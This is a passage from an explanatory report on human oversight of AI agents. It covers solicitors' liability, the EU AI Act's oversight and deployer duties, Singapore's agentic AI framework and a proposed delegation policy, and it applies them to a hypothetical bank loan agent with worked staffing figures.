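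His objection is strongest for an employed solicitor. Suppose her firm buys an agent and expects her to approve 400 documents in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. A heavier penalty wouldn't give her more time, and if she would lose her job by refusing, she may sign anyway. The objection is much weaker for Young, who designed his system, owns part of the firm and can slow the work down. He is also the firm's compliance officer and accepts that he answers to the regulator and the courts for how the system works.

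Thomson Reuters, which sells research and AI software to lawyers, also pointed in 2026 to the gap between what professionals answer for and what they can check. It convened the Trust in AI Alliance, a group that includes the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, to discuss how to make agents trustworthy. Because the company sells traceable sources and better records, it has an interest in presenting the gap as one that better products can close. Such products would help, but they wouldn't give the solicitor with 400 documents the time to use them.

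The two views conflict less if we separate what the client is owed from who finally bears the loss. The client should be able to claim from the firm without proving which part of the system failed. The firm can then recover money from the vendor if the software was defective, and a regulator can discipline the managers who set the workload as well as the person who signed. Ayinde and Rule 5.1 already give some support to holding managers responsible.

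Recovering money from vendors is harder because software contracts often cap what a vendor must pay. Suppose a firm pays £3,000 a year for an agent, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the agent misses a deadline and a client loses £20,000, the firm or its insurer bears £17,000. If the same fault affects 40 clients, the loss is £800,000 and the vendor still pays £3,000. Garfield's direct clients don't face this split between vendor and law firm, because the same company is both. But Garfield also offers its system to other law firms, whose solicitors would answer for documents from a system they didn't design. Before relying on it, they should find out how much Garfield would have to pay under the contract if one fault affected all their clients, and test the system on their own cases.

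## What the EU and Singapore ask of human oversight

Courts have extended lawyers' existing duty of supervision to cover AI. The European Union's AI Act of June 2024, which binds firms in many industries, makes human oversight a separate legal duty, but its article on oversight doesn't mention agents. Singapore has published a voluntary framework written for agents.

A hypothetical bank makes the two easier to compare. It receives 2,000 applications for personal loans a week. Its agent reads payslips and bank statements, queries a credit register, approves 1,200 applications that clearly meet the bank's rules and refuses 300 that clearly don't. It passes the other 500 to three loan officers, who each have 30 hours a week for reviews. A proper review takes ten minutes, so these cases take up about 83 of the officers' combined 90 hours.

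### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count, including hiring and managing workers, assessing students, judging creditworthiness, assessing insurance risk and deciding who gets benefits, according to *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations and what enterprises must do*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The loan agent is therefore high-risk. Annex I covers AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, so a system that renews prescriptions could also count if it qualifies as a medical device. Annex III has no entry for changing live software or paying suppliers.

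Article 6(3) exempts some listed uses that pose little risk, such as narrow procedural tasks. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give examples, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The exemption wouldn't help this bank, because it excludes systems that profile people, and predicting whether someone will repay a loan is profiling.

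Keeping a person involved wouldn't take the agent out of the high-risk class either, because the draft guidelines make oversight a requirement for high-risk systems, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains. Under the same draft, agentic systems are assessed as a whole, so the bank couldn't avoid the duties by splitting the agent into a document reader, a scorer and a letter writer.

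The European Commission has said little so far about how to supervise an agent. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft guidance covers only classification, with guidance on the duties themselves to follow. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA, reports the Commission's view that the AI Act fully covers agents although it never defines the term. But the Commission's own *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

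Firms also have more time to prepare, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The bank has 16 more months to comply.

### Article 14: what overseers must be able to do

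The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. Article 14 mostly binds the provider. Its first paragraph requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, including harm from foreseeable misuse, especially where the Act's other requirements leave some risk.

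The third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column below applies this list to the bank.

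| What overseers must be able to do | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Know that the agent often misreads the accounts of self-employed people |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a "clear" refusal may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of repayment |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Approve an applicant whom the agent refused |
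| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt all decisions without leaving a loan half paid out |

A provider can build an override and a stop button and test that they work. It is harder to make the people overseeing a system aware of automation bias, and the trial with doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

The list in Article 14 fits advisory software better than an agent. If software recommends a decision, the loan officer sees each recommendation and can disregard it. When an agent refuses 300 loan applicants by itself, the officer can reverse any refusal, but nothing brings them to her attention. She depends on monitoring to find the refusals she should review, and Article 14 doesn't specify how closely anyone must monitor or what counts as an anomaly.

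The fifth paragraph is much more specific, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a camera feed. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person notices 70% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. Separate checks matter because a second person who has seen the first one's answer may simply agree with it. National or EU law can waive the rule if it considers two checks disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could do a great deal of harm.

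The bank needs no second signature. It could still require one for its largest loans.

### Article 26: what the bank must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank, as a deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must tell applicants that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

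If the bank has reason to think the agent may present a risk to people's health, safety or rights even when used according to the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately. A bank meets the Act's requirement for ordinary monitoring by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes.

The only change Article 26 requires a deployer to make in how much the system does is to suspend its use. The article describes no step between normal use and suspension, such as moving from sampled review to prior approval when the agent's error rate rises. The bank may add such steps, since the article preserves its freedom to organise its own staff and activities.

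### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as the first comprehensive guide to deploying agents. Following it is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. In May, after comments from more than 60 companies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and communications, published a revised version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

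The framework advises a firm to limit an agent's powers before deploying it. The firm should consider how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could reverse it and how much freedom the agent has, then grant only the access the task requires. Where possible, software outside the agent should enforce the limits. A person shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than she has, so a loan officer who may lend up to €10,000 couldn't have an agent approve a €20,000 loan.

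In the framework, two companies describe how they do this. Dayos, which sells business software, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks some of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, is more cautious. Its agents, which have far less authority than the invented loan agent, draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from, and people make every decision.

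IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. (In this report, a pause for unusual behaviour is an escalation.) IMDA's examples of high-stakes actions include final decisions in high-risk fields such as healthcare and law. It doesn't name lending, but refusing a loan can leave someone unable to repair the car they drive to work, so lending decisions probably need a human checkpoint too.

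The framework divides responsibility among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams protect them, and the staff who use them follow the policies and report problems. Contracts should specify what outside suppliers are responsible for. At the bank, the board would be responsible for letting the agent refuse applicants, and the product team would be responsible if the agent misread payslips. The framework doesn't cover who compensates an applicant who loses money because of a wrong refusal.

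The revised version focuses most on tired and inattentive approvers. Requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, a firm can require reviewers to give a written reason before they approve or reject. IMDA advises firms to track override rates and response times, which could also show whether insurers' doctors are signing without reviewing. Firms can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. If two officers override 8% of the agent's proposals and a third overrides 1% of similar cases, the bank should find out why. But this comparison won't reveal a problem if all three approve everything. Planting errors in the queue would reveal it, but the framework doesn't suggest doing so.

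Sending approvers fewer requests also helps. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents in stages and found that approvers had too much to read. It now lets its developers run agents in a sandbox, where some commands need no approval.

If approvers are unreachable, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, IMDA recommends denying the action by default. For the loan agent, this should mean holding the application until an approver is free. If a programmer took "deny" to mean refusing the loan, a staff shortage would cause hundreds of wrong refusals.

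### What both texts leave to the bank

Neither text gives a number for the quantities that determine how much checking gets done.

| Question | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework | Left to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the agent do alone? | No list of actions | Least access necessary, with approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Which cases are clear |
| Who supervises? | Competent people with training, authority and support | Four groups with separate responsibilities | Names and staffing |
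| When must supervision tighten? | Suspend use if it may endanger people or their rights | Alerts and reviews after important changes | The level that sets off an alert |
| How many cases may one person oversee? | No limit | No limit, but watch response times | The limit |
| What if nobody answers? | The system can halt in a safe state | Deny the action by default | How long applicants wait |

Suppose a large local employer announces that it will close. Last month's payslip becomes a poor guide to next month's income, and the agent marks 1,000 applications as doubtful instead of 500. The three officers now have 5.4 minutes for each case. They still have the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, and they may still be following all of the bank's written rules.

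Singapore's framework comes closer to dealing with this because it recommends reviewing an agent when its performance declines or business conditions change. That would prompt the bank to recheck how the agent treats income. But someone first has to decide that a factory closure counts as a change in business conditions, and the bank still needs to find the reviewers.

A legislator could not easily supply the missing limit on cases per person, because an officer might need two minutes for a simple loan and an hour for a business with three sets of accounts. The bank can find a suitable pace by planting errors and measuring how many an officer catches at different speeds. Suppose 10% of the agent's proposals in doubtful cases are wrong, and an officer catches 70% of errors at ten minutes a case and 40% at five. In 30 hours she can review 180 cases slowly, catching 12.6 errors, or 360 quickly,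 catching 14.4. The faster pace is better if the alternative is to leave 180 cases unreviewed. If her catch rate at five minutes is only 30%, she catches 10.8 errors and the slower pace is better. Halving the time per case is worthwhile only if her catch rate falls by no more than half. If the applications can safely wait, the bank should keep the slower pace anyway.

### Writing the decisions down

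In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose a document that would contain most of these missing decisions. They argue that software teams often leave an agent's authority implicit in its prompts and tool settings, where managers and auditors are unlikely to find it.

The first step in their method is to decide whether the task needs an agent. A task is a strong candidate if its steps can't be fixed in advance, its information is messy, it requires actions across several systems, people can check its progress and the team can contain its risks. Before building anything, the team must also set a measurable target for improving on the existing process. If a fixed workflow already performs adequately, the task doesn't need an agent. For example, a bank that receives every applicant's income in a standard electronic format might be better off with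 ordinary rules.

The measurable improvement needs to be tested on enough cases to distinguish it from luck. In one example, a hospital agent must reduce errors in reconciling patients' medicines by at least 20% over 90 discharges. If the usual error rate were 10%, an agent no better than the old process would still pass this test 31% of the time.

If the task justifies an agent, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy with six parts. The main part sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The agent may take autonomous actions without review, must get a person's approval for the advisory actions it proposes, and may never take prohibited actions, whatever its instructions. In the hospital example, the agent reads charts on its own, drafts discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may not sign a discharge order. The policy for the loan agent might look like this.

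| Part | Possible entry for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide within two working days, and stop after two failed attempts to resolve conflicting documents |
| Authority | Alone: approve applications that meet every rule. With approval: refuse anyone, or approve a doubtful case. Never: change the lending rules |
| Information | Trust the credit register over the applicant's own figures, and delete bank statements after the legal retention period |
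| Coordination | Pass conflicts to a loan officer with the documents and the reason |
| Assurance | Log every decision, and have officers check a random 3% of automatic approvals |
| Evolution | After a model update, repeat the tests for every tier and every escalation rule |

Refusals need approval here because a rejected applicant may never learn that the agent misread a payslip. EU data protection law also restricts significant decisions made without any human involvement, and lists automatic refusal of online credit as an example. Requiring approval adds 50 hours of review a week, so the bank needs five officers instead of three. Writing the policy lets the bank see this staffing need before the agent starts work.

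Control can return to a person in several ways. In the hospital example, the agent stops if chart data is still missing after two hours. It escalates conflicts to a clinician after a set number of attempts. If a time limit passes, it hands the whole case to the clinician on call. Arora and colleagues leave the number of attempts open because it depends on the task.

The bank could use a stop condition to tighten supervision across all cases. Normally 25% of applications are doubtful. If the daily share passed 35%, the agent would lose its authority to approve loans alone until the head of lending had examined the cause. With 400 applications a day, chance alone would almost never raise the share that far, but the factory closure would push it to 50%.

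Such a rule also needs a plan for the extra work. Five officers have a total of 150 hours a week, but reviewing all 2,000 applications would take 333 hours. The bank would need to borrow staff, tell applicants to expect slower decisions, or restrict the stop to applicants whose income depends on the factory. None of the policy's six parts covers reviewers' capacity, so the bank should add a seventh, setting the maximum number of cases per officer and explaining what happens when the queue exceeds it.

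The policy is a proposal. Two experienced practitioners advised on it, and both of its examples are illustrative. Nobody has tested whether teams that write such a policy supervise their agents better, or whether they update it after something goes wrong.

### Whether the law asks too much of people

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Article 14 relies on human oversight without any evidence that it works. The Swedish breast cancer screening trial provides some evidence that it can, but the experiments with doctors and with testers of coding agents support the worry. A law that assumes people will notice errors they usually miss can make a system look safe and leave the overseer to take the blame. Arora and colleagues cite research which found that oversight is often designed into a system but absent when people use it.

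Records may also fail to show what a person reviewed before making a decision. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum run by the Commission, raises the question of whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overruled an AI system, what the clinician saw, which version of the model was running and how confident it was. The logs that Article 26 requires come from the AI system, so they may show that a loan officer pressed "approve" without showing whether she had opened the payslips. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a loan can run for years.

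A defender of the Act can reply that Article 14 is mainly about design. Before selling a system, the provider has to build it so that people can understand, override and stop it. Without that duty, a bank might buy an agent whose decisions nobody could reverse and discover the problem during an emergency. Oversight is also meant to deal with the risk that remains after the Act's other requirements are met, so the overseer isn't the only safeguard under the Act. A commenter in *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on the same forum, similarly describes supervision during use and accountability for design as interdependent parts of one system.

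People may have reasons to want a human involved in a decision even if that human catches few errors. Safin and Balta cite a study in which people considered decisions left entirely to AI less fair than decisions that a human helped make. That justifies giving a rejected applicant someone to talk to, but not counting that person as a check on the agent's accuracy.

The defence is convincing for stop buttons, overrides and clear displays, which a provider can build and a regulator can test. It is weaker for vigilance, which no design can guarantee. Safin and Balta offer a better response, which is that the less chance people have to correct an agent's errors, the less the agent should be able to do. On that view, a bank that can't find enough attentive reviewers should take away the agent's power to refuse applicants rather than just ask its officers to concentrate harder.

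The Act could support this approach because it first requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could ask the bank to plant errors and report how many its officers catch, and could treat a very low figure as a breach. It could instead accept a training certificate and a stop button as sufficient. The Commission's promised guidance on the high-risk duties may show which of these it expects.
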